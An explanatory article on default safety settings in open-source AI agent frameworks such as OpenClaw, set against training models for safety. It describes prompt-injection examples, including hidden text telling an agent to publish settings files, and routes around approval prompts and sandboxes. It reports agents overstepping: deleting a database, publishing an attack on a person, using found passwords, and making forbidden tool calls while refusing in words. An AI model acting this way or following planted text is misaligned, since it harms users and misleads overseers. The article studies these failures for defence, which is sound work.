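# Safety defaults in open-source agent frameworks and in the models they run

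## How a framework turns a model into an agent, and where safeguards can sit

An AI agent is a language model that acts on the world through a program built around it. On its own, the model only reads and writes text. The surrounding program, called a framework, harness or scaffold, gives the model tools, memory, instructions and permissions. It also carries out the actions specified in the model's text, such as reading a file, running a command, sending an email or publishing a page. Many frameworks are open source, meaning anyone may read, copy and change the code. A prominent example is OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as Telegram and Slack. Whoever installs, configures and runs an agent is its operator.

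A chatbot's mistake produces a bad answer, but the same mistake by an agent can delete a folder or send a private document to a stranger. Model developers can lower that risk through training. Framework developers can lower it too, because their code receives the model's requests before carrying them out. Much of their influence comes through defaults, the settings that apply unless the person installing the software changes them. Defaults determine whether the agent pauses for approval, which folders and websites it can reach, how much it may spend or publish, and what personality it starts with.

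### The agent loop

Suppose an operator runs a walking club's website and types, "Write up Saturday's walk from my notes and put it on the club blog."

The framework adds that sentence to a much longer text, called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, a list of tools with the details each one needs, a description of which folders and network connections are open, the name of the current folder, and finally the operator's request. The model reads the prompt and replies. If the reply is an ordinary message, the work is over. Otherwise, the reply contains a tool call, which is a request for the framework to run a command, send a message, edit a file or open a page. A tool call is also text, but in a fixed format that a program can parse.

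Here the model's first tool call is to read the file of notes. The framework opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then calls a tool to list photographs, and the framework fetches the list, adds it and sends everything again. The third and most important call is to a tool named something like "publish post", with a title and four paragraphs. The framework passes these to the blog's server and adds the server's answer to the prompt. The model then replies that the post is up, and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool call. A small question may need one or two trips around this loop. A complex job can chain dozens of tool calls, according to *How the agent loop works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

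A model's request to act always passes through code that can block it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions that a framework's builder has to make, describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". When the code blocks a request, the model receives the refusal as text and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

### Five places to stop a blog post

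A tool call that writes up a country walk is about as harmless as tool calls get, so it is useful for showing where a safeguard could stop a call.

The earliest place for a safeguard is the model's training. A model trained to be careful about publishing might never propose the call, or might show the operator a draft first. This doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular post, because the model has read the notes and the request and can respond to what the post contains, such as a member's home address.

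The next part is the instruction files, whose text the framework places in the prompt on every run. The framework's developers write some of this text, and the operator can add more. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists several such files, including AGENTS.md, which contains working rules, and SOUL.md, which describes who the model is and how it should behave. If the model follows a line such as "show me every post before you publish it", the write-up would stop at the draft stage.

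If the model proposes the call anyway, it reaches the permission layer, code that checks each tool call before it runs. This code can allow the call, refuse it, or raise a permission prompt, which pauses the agent and asks a person to approve. The simplest version is an allowlist, which permits only listed commands, senders or addresses. More elaborate versions use a second model to check calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. One of the actions it is meant to block is similar to the blog post example. An agent that needs help debugging a script prepares to upload it to a snippet page on GitHub, the code-hosting site, though the user may consider the script confidential.

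A call that the permission layer approves may still run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. If the blog's address is not permitted, the connection fails and the post is not published. As Joshi points out, a sandbox filters by path and address, not by intent. Once the blog's address is permitted, the sandbox therefore lets through any post, whether kind or cruel.

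The last place a safeguard can sit is the outside service, here the company that hosts the blog. Its server checks the access key sent with the request. The company can reject the post, hold it for review, limit how many posts an account makes in an hour, or take the page down later. The club could also give its agent an account that can save drafts but not publish them. That limit would hold even if every safeguard on the operator's computer failed.

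Different people control these places.

| Place | Who sets it up | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | The developer of the model | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone able to retrain it |
| Instruction files | The framework's authors, then the operator | The operator, anyone who shares the project's files, and often the agent |
| Permission layer | The framework's authors | The operator, or an administrator in a company |
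| Sandbox | The framework's authors, or the operator | The operator, or an administrator in a company |
| Outside service | The company that runs it | That company; the operator only picks the account and its access key |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Operators who cannot retrain a model can still swap it for another, since many frameworks work with models from several developers. The table also lists the agent itself, because an agent can sometimes change its own instructions. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a user's account of running OpenClaw, describes an agent that updates its own instruction files as it works, including its notes about its user and a short section of lessons in its personality file. An agent like this can edit any safeguard written in those files.

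Companies can take some of this control away from individual users. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) describes settings that an administrator installs and that a user's own configuration cannot override. A person running an open-source framework at home has no administrator and can edit the code as well as the settings.

### Advisory and enforced safeguards

An advisory safeguard is a rule in the model's instructions, which works only if the model follows it. An enforced safeguard is a limit that code outside the model applies, whatever the model decides. OpenClaw's developers write that the safety guardrails in their system prompt "are advisory" and that anyone who wants hard limits should use tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and allowlists. Training shapes how the model behaves, including how faithfully it follows advisory rules, and fits neither category.

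Take a rule that most operators would want, "ask before deleting". As an instruction it is one line in a text file:

> Ask me before you delete anything.

As code it looks more like this:

```
when the model requests a command:
    if the command would delete a file:
        show the command to the operator and wait for an answer
        if the answer is not "yes":
            return "The operator refused. Nothing was deleted."
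    run the command and return its output
```

The written line works only if the model gives it enough weight among thousands of other words, recognizes that the command it is about to propose deletes something, and then stops to ask. Anthropic's engineers warn that a model that follows such a line most of the time can still fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions. The code depends on none of this, so the pause happens even if the model fails to apply the rule.

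The code does depend on its second line, which has to recognize deletion. The standard delete command is easy to spot. It is harder to spot a script that the model wrote a minute earlier and now runs by name, or a "move" command that overwrites the only copy of a file. Joshi discusses this problem for commands in general and suggests approving a command automatically only when a strict reading accounts for every character, and asking about anything else. This leads to more interruptions over commands that are odd but harmless. The code therefore works reliably, but only on the forms of deletion its author thought of, whereas the instruction covers all deletion unreliably. A sandbox that makes the folder read-only doesn't need to recognize deletion, but it also prevents the agent from cleaning up its own temporary files there.

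Code can also enforce a model's judgment. When a second model reviews a tool call, as in Anthropic's auto mode, the framework's code sends the call to the reviewer and acts on the verdict. The agent therefore cannot skip the review, but the verdict can still be wrong.

An enforced safeguard covers only the calls that go through it. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) lists "complete mediation" among its design principles, which requires every interaction between the model and the world to pass through the framework. Real frameworks have gaps in this coverage. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If the walking club's "publish post" tool came from such a server, the post would not go through the sandbox described in the previous section.

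Most designs combine instructions in the prompt with safeguards enforced in code. One of the generated frameworks in *HASTE* (2026) has a system prompt that instructs the model to verify permissions before acting and never to weaken security controls. It also has code that blocks changes to those controls. Similarly, Codex describes its sandbox in the prompt. The description doesn't restrict the model, but it lets the model plan within the sandbox's limits instead of attempting actions that will be blocked.

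### Four sources of harm

Safeguards differ in what they are good against, and the walking club's blog can go wrong in at least four ways.

Some harm comes from **honest mistakes**, as when the agent publishes the write-up with the members' phone numbers still in it, or posts it to the wrong site. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) uses the term "harmful misoperation" for cases in which an agent turns a vague or half-understood goal into steps that the user did not want and cannot undo. Operators also make mistakes, such as giving the agent an access key with more power than the job needs. Safeguards in any of the five places can help, because everyone involved wants the mistake caught. Even an advisory rule has a fair chance of working, since nothing is pushing the model to break it.

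**Prompt injection** is text planted in an email, web page or file that the model mistakes for an instruction. Say the agent looks up bus times for the write-up, and the timetable page contains a sentence, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to include the contents of the settings folder in whatever they publish. A human visitor can't see the sentence, but the model receives it in the same prompt as the operator's request, because the agent loop adds every tool result to that prompt. Labels in the prompt mark which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, and models are trained to give them different weight, but the model still has to work out which sentences to obey. A planted sentence can spoil a chatbot's answer, but Li and colleagues stress that in an agent it can redirect a program that holds passwords and can send data.

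Restricting who may message the agent does not close this route. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that even if only the owner can write to the agent, any page, email or document it reads can carry hostile instructions. Frameworks often put markers around outside text to label it as data. OpenClaw also strips out special character sequences that some model servers would read as the start of a new system message, which an attacker could use to forge an instruction from a higher authority. Joshi recommends markers of this kind but warns that the text inside them can still sway the model. An advisory rule against obeying web pages has a similar weakness, because the model may follow the planted text instead. If a sandbox hides the settings folder, the model cannot publish the folder's contents even when it follows the planted instructions.

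An operator who intends harm might want two hundred posts accusing a local official of invented crimes. This person can delete the safety instruction, approve every permission prompt and lift the sandbox's restrictions. OpenClaw's developers say of their enforced controls that "operators can disable these by design". The remaining safeguards are the model's own refusal and whatever the blog host does. If the operator runs an open-weight model with its refusals trained away, only the host's safeguards remain.

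**An agent can arrive at harmful conduct itself.** For example, a club member complains about an error in the write-up, and the agent looks up the member's past and publishes an attack on them, though no one asked for it and no planted text suggested it. In milder cases, which Anthropic's engineers describe as "overeager" behavior, an agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, such as by using a password it happened to find. In the most extreme case, a model pursues a goal of its own. Advisory rules look weakest against harm of this kind, because they depend on the judgment that has failed. Enforced limits can hold if the agent cannot loosen them, which is why OpenClaw's tool for changing settings refuses to rewrite the ones that govern command approvals. But a limit on publishing has to apply to all posts or rely on someone reading them, because code that checks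 only the tool and the address cannot distinguish the attack on the member from the account of Saturday's walk.

The boundaries between these sources are blurry, and other authors draw them differently. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) divides harms first by whether the operator means well, then by whether the fault lies with the agent, the operator's configuration or outside content. Anthropic's engineers list overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, and argue that the defense in all four cases is to block the action. That is right for those cases, but their list omits the malicious operator, and the operator is usually the person who can turn the blocking off.

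Framework defaults cover the instruction files, the permission layer and the sandbox, which are three of the five places where safeguards can sit. An operator who changes nothing gets the framework developers' choices for all three. The questions are which of the four kinds of harm those choices can reduce, which depend on the model however well the framework is built, and who maintains the defaults once people rely on them.

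## What popular frameworks allow before anyone changes the settings

The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It was called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and then Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw in January 2026. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a post on the forum Hacker News brought it wide attention late that month. Within a few days the project had two million visitors and millions of installations, and it was gaining stars (bookmarks) faster than any other project on GitHub. Hobbyists bought so many Mac Minis to run their agents that the machines sold out. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site meant for agents instead of people, and by the end of the week users had directed more than a million agents to set up accounts there.

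The same article reports cost overruns, exposed access keys and security breaches. Some of these problems came from flaws in the software, and others from inexperienced users who had misconfigured it. Malicious "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities, also spread. Many of the people installing OpenClaw had no background in security, so its default settings mattered a lot.

### A new OpenClaw installation

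OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, holds the agent's connections to chat apps, its settings and its access keys. By default, it also runs the agent's commands, usually on the operator's own computer. As of late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation describes two settings that control those commands. The "security" setting can block every command, permit only those on an allowlist, or permit them all, which is the default. The "ask" setting determines whether the agent pauses for approval before every command, only before those missing from the allowlist, or never, which is the default.

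The sandbox is also off by default. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes a basic installation as a personal assistant for "one trusted operator", and commands run on the gateway's computer without prompts. If the walking club's agent follows the hidden sentence in the bus timetable, no permission prompt or sandbox will keep it from reaching the settings folder.

Other defaults are stricter. The gateway accepts connections only from its own computer, and the operator must set up a working login before it will accept any from elsewhere. If a command needs approval and nobody can be reached to give it, OpenClaw blocks the command. If the operator turns on the standard Docker sandbox, commands run in a container (a sealed-off environment with its own files) that has no network connection and a read-only system folder. A built-in list, which the operator cannot disable, keeps certain credential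 and system folders out of any sandbox.

Tightening the command settings takes one line:

```
openclaw exec-policy preset cautious
```

With this preset, the agent runs commands on the allowlist, asks about the rest, and refuses if nobody answers. But programming languages such as Python can run code typed directly into a command, so an operator who puts Python on the allowlist without restricting its arguments has allowed almost anything, perhaps without realizing it. OpenClaw has a setting that sends many commands containing such code for approval, but it is off by default.

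### Open, partial, closed and tiered defaults

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, studied 21 widely used agent systems through their public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports up to April 2026. Most of the 21 have safeguards of some kind. Sixteen let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, and 15 can pause for approval. The systems differ more in what they do before anyone configures them, and Wang and colleagues sort these starting positions into four classes:

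- An **open** default allows every action until the user restricts it. Aider, a coding assistant for the terminal, is their example.
- A **partial** default allows common actions and stops at dangerous ones, as Anthropic's Claude Code does.
- A **closed** default denies actions until someone permits them. They put OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, in this class.
- A **tiered** default sets different rules at different layers. This is where they place OpenClaw.

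Codex's relatively closed defaults still let it edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking each time. It pauses when an action would go outside the sandbox.

The table combines Wang and colleagues' findings with OpenClaw's own documentation. It includes LangGraph and CrewAI, which are libraries programmers use to build their own agents. A dash means that Wang and colleagues give no default.

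| Framework | Do commands run without asking? | Sandbox | Network | Class | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Yes | Off | Open; closed in the standard Docker sandbox | Tiered, but see below | Version 2026.4.2 onward; documentation of November 2026 |
| Codex CLI | Yes inside the sandbox; it asks before going outside | On | Off | Closed | April 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | No | Can use the operating system's sandbox or a container | — | Closed | April 2026 |
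| Claude Code (not open source) | No | The user can switch it on or off | Per-site allowlist in the sandbox | Partial | April 2026 |
| Aider | — | None | No sandbox to restrict it | Open | April 2026 |
| LangChain and LangGraph | Yes, unless the programmer adds a pause | Limits sit in the library's code | — | — | April 2026 |
| CrewAI | Depends on the tools the programmer gives each task | Limits sit in the library's code | — | — | April 2026 |

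Claude Code is included for comparison. Unlike an open-source licence, its licence doesn't let users release their own version with different defaults. They can only change the settings Anthropic offers.

The rows dated April 2026 are more than seven months old, a long time for this kind of software. They also come from a survey of many products, which is more likely to miss a recent change than a project's own documentation.

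The default settings of two other projects are unclear. Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, can run its terminal, file and Python work in a separate environment if the operator configures one, according to OpenClaw's developers, who make a competing product. OpenHands, a coding agent, has a sandbox for running commands, kept separate from the files of the project it is working on.

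Wang and colleagues list six kinds of things that people can set boundaries around: tools and commands, files, networks, the environments where code runs, code repositories and cloud resources, and outside services with their credentials. The list omits spending and the number of messages or posts an agent may send. An agent can work inside a tight sandbox and still run up a large bill with its model provider. The list also omits personality files, such as the SOUL.md that OpenClaw supplies.

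Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their collection to open defaults, but their evidence is weaker than that claim. The incident they name is from July 2025, when Replit Agent, a commercial coding agent, deleted a live database. Elsewhere in the paper, they trace the deletion to a sandbox whose settings were too broad, which is a different fault from having no restrictions. They also list Copilot CLI's "YOLO mode" and Cursor's "Auto-Run" as open defaults, though the paper describes both products' ordinary defaults as stricter than these modes. Open defaults plausibly cause more accidents, but showing this would require counting incidents relative to how much people use each kind of system, which Wang and colleagues don't do.

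A strict default can also loosen with use. A study of 21 systems found that in most of them, permissions can grow during a session but not shrink. Each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent gains another action it can take without asking. The study found any support for narrowing permissions again only in OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator settings.

### Which description of OpenClaw is right

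Wang and colleagues write that OpenClaw denies by default at the agent layer and allows the tools inside the sandbox. According to OpenClaw's documentation, commands run on the operator's computer without approval prompts. The two accounts differ mostly because they describe different versions of OpenClaw.

Their entry relies on a security analysis of OpenClaw from March 2026. In early April, OpenClaw's developers released version 2026.4.2, which changed the defaults for commands on the gateway and on paired devices to "security=full with ask=off". They called this "YOLO mode". The "Breaking" section of the release notes, which warns users about changes that could disrupt an existing setup, covers two plugins whose settings had moved. The new command default appears further down, in a general list of changes, so an operator who checked only the warnings would have missed it.

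However, the older default was less strict than it looks. According to the February 2026 documentation for CoderClaw, a fork (separately maintained copy) of OpenClaw, commands went to the sandbox by default, but the sandbox itself was off. The commands therefore ran directly on the operator's computer without approval. To get approval prompts, the operator had to choose the gateway as the place to run commands and then configure approvals. The April release changed the policy for the gateway and paired devices, but a person who installed the software in February and changed nothing probably got no prompts either.

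A reader who looked up the policy in March would have found approval rules that a default installation never used. Readers could easily make a similar mistake with the current documentation, which prints a sample policy file whose default is "deny" and gives the actual default further down the page.

One part of this arrangement has become safer since February. By July, according to OpenClaw's documentation, a command explicitly sent to the sandbox would fail if no sandbox was running, instead of running on the operator's computer. This protects an operator who mistakenly believes the sandbox is on, but not one who never asked for a sandbox.

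OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, a blog post that was online by May 2026, introduces a middle option called "auto" mode. Commands on the allowlist run at once. For any other command, a second model receives the command's text, the folder it would run in and some technical details, and it can approve a single run if the risk is low. If the reviewing model is unsure or doesn't answer in time, OpenClaw asks a person. Operators have to turn this mode on themselves. "We are not changing the default today," the developers wrote, though they would consider it if the mode proved useful. By late November the reviewing model could also approve medium-risk commands, but OpenClaw still ran everything without asking by default.

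### Isolation and records in 70 projects

In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. Sixty-seven were open source. The other three included Claude Code, which Wei studied using a leaked copy of its code. AI agents helped find the relevant parts of each project, and human researchers checked the evidence and made the final judgments. When people re-examined 15 projects, they agreed with the first round of coding on 94% of entries.

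Wei sorted the projects by how they isolate the actions an agent takes:

| Isolation | Share of projects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Actions run directly on the computer, with the framework's full access |
| Separate process | 45% | Actions run in a program of their own, with basic limits on resources |
| Container | 31% | Actions run in an environment with its own files and network rules |
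| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | Actions run in a restricted format that receives only the abilities it is given |

The largest group runs commands in a separate process, which offers less protection than the word "isolation" suggests. A separate process can stop a runaway command from crashing the framework, but unless something else restricts it, it can normally open the same files and reach the same websites as the program that started it. This separation would not have protected the walking club's settings folder. By Wei's figures, 62% of the projects have either this kind of separation or none.

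Records of what the agent did are weaker still. Wei found no log of security events in 40% of the projects and only simple text logs in another 35%. A further 20% keep structured records of who did what and when, and the remaining 5% keep records designed so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. If the walking club's agent published an attack on a member, an operator using one of the other projects might struggle to identify or prove which message or web page had caused it.

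Wei describes approval requirements ranging from none, through one-off confirmations, to detailed policies, but does not give the share of projects with each. The closest figure is for policy engines, which check requested actions against a set of rules. Every project with container isolation had one, compared with 23% of the rest.

That is a striking difference, and it makes sense that developers who invest in one safeguard would invest in another. But the statistics Wei reports alongside it don't add up. "Support" is supposed to be the share of all projects that have both features. Since only 31% have containers, the support for containers plus policy engines can't be higher than 0.31, yet Wei gives 0.89. "Lift" compares how often a feature appears alongside another with how common it is overall. If all of the container projects and 23% of the others have policy engines, then about 47%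 of all projects have one:

0.31 × 1.00 + 0.69 × 0.23 ≈ 0.47

The lift should then be 1.00 ÷ 0.47, or about 2.1, but Wei reports 3.4. The percentages for isolation and records also look rounded, since 5% of 70 projects would be 3.5. They still show that strong isolation is a minority choice, but I wouldn't rely on differences of a few percentage points.

A larger problem with reading these shares as defaults is that Wei recorded what each project's code contains, and a feature can be present but switched off. OpenClaw's code includes containers, approvals and detailed policies, and Wei labels its safety mechanisms "Enterprise", the same as Claude Code's. But a new user starts with the containers and approvals turned off. The share of people whose agents run in a container is therefore probably lower than the share of projects that offer one.

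### Routes that a safeguard misses

Even when a safeguard is switched on, it covers only the calls that go through it, so an agent can often reach a protected file through the shell, a file-editing tool or a plugin instead.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source projects with at least 100 GitHub stars each, as they stood in May 2026. They found that 152 of them gave the agent overlapping ways to do similar things. Gemini CLI, for example, can act through the shell, file tools, a browser, web requests and plugins, so its developers have to keep the rules consistent across all of these.

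They then checked whether each project had the safeguards that its routes called for:

| What the agent can reach | Projects | With approval controls | With a sandbox or other isolation | With protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 148 | 137 (93%) | 103 (70%) | 94 (64%) |
| Files | 153 | — | 107 (70%) | 98 (64%) |
| Passwords and access keys | 155 | 142 (92%) | 107 (69%) | 99 (64%) |

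In more than a third of the projects that handle secrets, the researchers found no code that controls where passwords and keys are stored or removes them from logs and tool call results. About three in ten of the projects with shell or file access had no isolation.

The approval figures look much better, but they count any project that has a relevant approval mechanism, even one that doesn't cover every route. In 123 projects, Dai and colleagues found that an action checked in one mode might also be available in another, such as an automatic mode, a setup script or a connection meant for other programs. A person testing the agent by chatting with it would see the approval prompt and might reasonably assume that it always appears.

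Some of the individual cases are more worrying than the totals. In hexstrike-ai, a request could reach the computer's shell without a login, and the researchers found no sandbox. In AgenticSeek, Python code written by the model could run where it might reach the system's secrets. Dai and colleagues present such cases as risks that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. They examined each project's files but did not attack the running software, so they may have missed protections elsewhere and counted safeguards that do not work.

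Of the 157 projects, 137 had ordinary software tests, but only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Hermes Agent was one of the eight, with tests covering its scheduled tasks and built-in skills. Without such tests, a developer can add a new route around an old safeguard without noticing. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each rule to the thing it protects, such as a file or a password, so that it applies however the agent reaches it. They also recommend tests that fail whenever someone removes the safeguard.

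OpenClaw's approval prompts show how hard it is to block every way an agent could bypass a safeguard. On a Mac, the prompt can appear as a window on the screen, so an agent that can control the mouse and keyboard could, in principle, click the button to approve its own command. OpenClaw blocks its built-in computer controls while a prompt is waiting and keeps the prompt out of the agent's screenshots, but the block doesn't extend to browser automation or other automation software on the same machine. The developers advise operators who don't trust the model not to combine approval prompts with unrestricted computer control.

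## The case for building safety into the model

By default, OpenClaw has no approval prompts and no sandbox, so the main protection for a user's files is the model's own behavior. One view of agent safety is that most of the effort should go into the model, whatever the framework's defaults. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful jobs, distrust instructions it finds in web pages, and check with someone before doing anything it can't undo. Because these habits are part of the model's parameters, they still apply when the operator switches frameworks, writes a new one, or deletes every safety rule from the instruction files.

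*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in OpenClaw with its default prompt and tools, planting hostile text in skill files, emails and web pages. Attacks meant to make the agent forward passwords or destroy data succeeded 60–63% of the time against GPT-5.1 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The framework was the same, so the difference came from the models. Sonnet was still far from safe, since 40% of all attacks against it succeeded, including 65% of those aimed at leaking data.

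### Two posts, one tool call

A trained model can also respond to what an action means. Suppose the walking club's agent drafts two posts about the local council, one criticizing a councillor's vote to close a footpath and one accusing the councillor of taking bribes, a claim the agent made up. A rule about tools would treat both posts the same way, but a model given the club's notes can detect that nothing in them supports the second post. A similar problem arose in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had turned down its code.

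Having a second model review each post doesn't remove the need for training, because the reviewer's judgment comes from training too.

### What developers train for

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI accepts that they will make mistakes and wants them to limit the damage by controlling side effects, staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The model should obey developers and users unless a request falls into certain categories, in which case it should refuse or give only a safe answer.

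Agents often get instructions that leave out many details. OpenAI expects the model to fill these in while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. If a club asks an agent to "write up Saturday's walk", the agent can reasonably choose a title, but emailing the post to all two hundred members would be a side effect that nobody requested.

Anthropic trains Claude toward the values in a document called Claude's constitution. To teach Claude to resist prompt injection, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The company plants hostile instructions in simulated web pages, some of them written to look urgent or official, and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. Anthropic also works to limit side effects. In the company's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was much less likely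 than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep its boundaries (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

### How often planted instructions still work

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection results for its models, including some from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures below come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

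| Model | Test | Attempts by the attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
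| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | — | 0% |

The number of attempts matters because planting text is cheap and an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would almost certainly succeed:

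1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.99

The measured figure was 63%, so the attempts are not independent. The model seems to resist attacks in some situations no matter how many times the attacker tries, and to fail fairly easily in others.

The setting matters just as much. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but failed in most of the graphical ones. The coding result may not hold for an assistant that reads email, chats and web pages.

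Opus 5's score of zero is impressive, but 129 scenarios is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3% (roughly 3 ÷ 129). Real attackers also look for attacks that the sample missed.

Some of the best results come from combining training with other defenses. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who says that attacks on Opus 5 fall to about zero when the company combines the trained model with injection-detecting probes and Claude Code's auto mode. Someone who runs Opus 5 in OpenClaw gets the training but not Claude Code's auto mode, and OpenClaw's similar option is off by default.

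Later models have improved further, though unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for planted instructions. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves, as Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes. If a stranger emails the walking club a "template" and the operator pastes it into the chat, the model receives the hostile text as part of the operator's own message.

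Cheaper models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this progress in Claude Haiku 5.5. This helps people who choose a small model to save money. However, an operator who switches to a less resistant model immediately loses the protection. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, some rival models had attack success rates as high as 92%.

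Training a model to spot planted commands may leave it open to planted facts. Wei and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 three web pages with the same design but different phrasing. The agent checked the content against other sources when it was phrased as an order, but accepted similar content phrased as fact. Three pages are thin evidence, but the weakness is plausible. An agent that ignores "send the fees to this account" might still copy "the club's account number is now..." into the next newsletter.

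### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A more basic objection is that developers may have trained models to refuse in text but not in their tool calls. Many safety tests check what a model writes, but an agent can write a refusal while its tool calls carry out the request.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured this in six models in February 2026. They gave each model simulated tools for work in fields such as medicine, law and finance, then tried to persuade it to use them on data it should not access. They ran each request under each of three system prompts. One was neutral, one added a paragraph telling the model to check that an action was authorized, and one urged it to call tools freely. The scoring program recorded the model's final message and its tool calls separately.

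| Model | Runs with no forbidden call: neutral prompt | Safety paragraph added | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Even with the safety paragraph, there were 219 runs, about 5% of the total, in which the model tried a forbidden call and then refused in its final message. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs but had already attempted the action in 211 of them.

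Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found a larger gap without trying to trick the models. Yu gave two models the same rules for handling financial transactions and tested them in 1,500 simulated scenarios, first as chatbots and then as agents with working tools. The models never broke the rules as chatbots, but they broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools.

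Some of the mismatches are less alarming than they sound. Because Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal by the last message, a model that opened a file and then declined to share it because of its contents would count as a mismatch. The model would still have read the file, though, and if the tool had sent an email instead, refusing afterward would have been useless.

Claude's lead is also open to dispute. Its results varied least with the prompt, which Cartagena and Teixeira take as a sign that its safety comes largely from training. But under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. The researchers conclude that Claude mostly avoided tools and was no better at following the policy. This may be too harsh, because the model should have refused these requests, and a proper refusal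 involves no tool call. Excluding runs without calls therefore also excludes Claude's successes. A better test would be to check whether Claude used its tools normally when the request was legitimate.

A rough keyword analysis classified 222 of Claude's 254 failures as cases where the model noticed the risk and went ahead anyway. In one such run, the prompt told Claude to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. Claude's reasoning identified this as manipulation and rejected the role, but it still requested four secret passwords and keys, planning to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". Code outside the model blocked the requests. A model that relies on access controls in this way is poorly suited to a framework that has almost none by default.

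Supporters of training can fairly reply that these results show what developers had trained for by early 2026, and that tool calls can be trained like any other model behavior. Anthropic's work on planted instructions is an example, and its injection results have improved quickly since then. But better resistance to instructions planted in web pages doesn't prove that models' actions now match their words.

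### What the model can't see

An operator who means harm can split the work among several models so that each task looks ordinary and none reveals the purpose. For example, one company's model collects public facts about an official, another writes "a short story in the style of a news report", and a third posts whatever is in a folder. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by another team in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time.

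This seriously limits what refusals can prevent, but a framework's defaults wouldn't do better, since this operator controls the framework too. Dividing the work also takes effort, and the model that publishes the story may still detect that it accuses a real person. How much that helps depends on the model. Opus 5.5, tested without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

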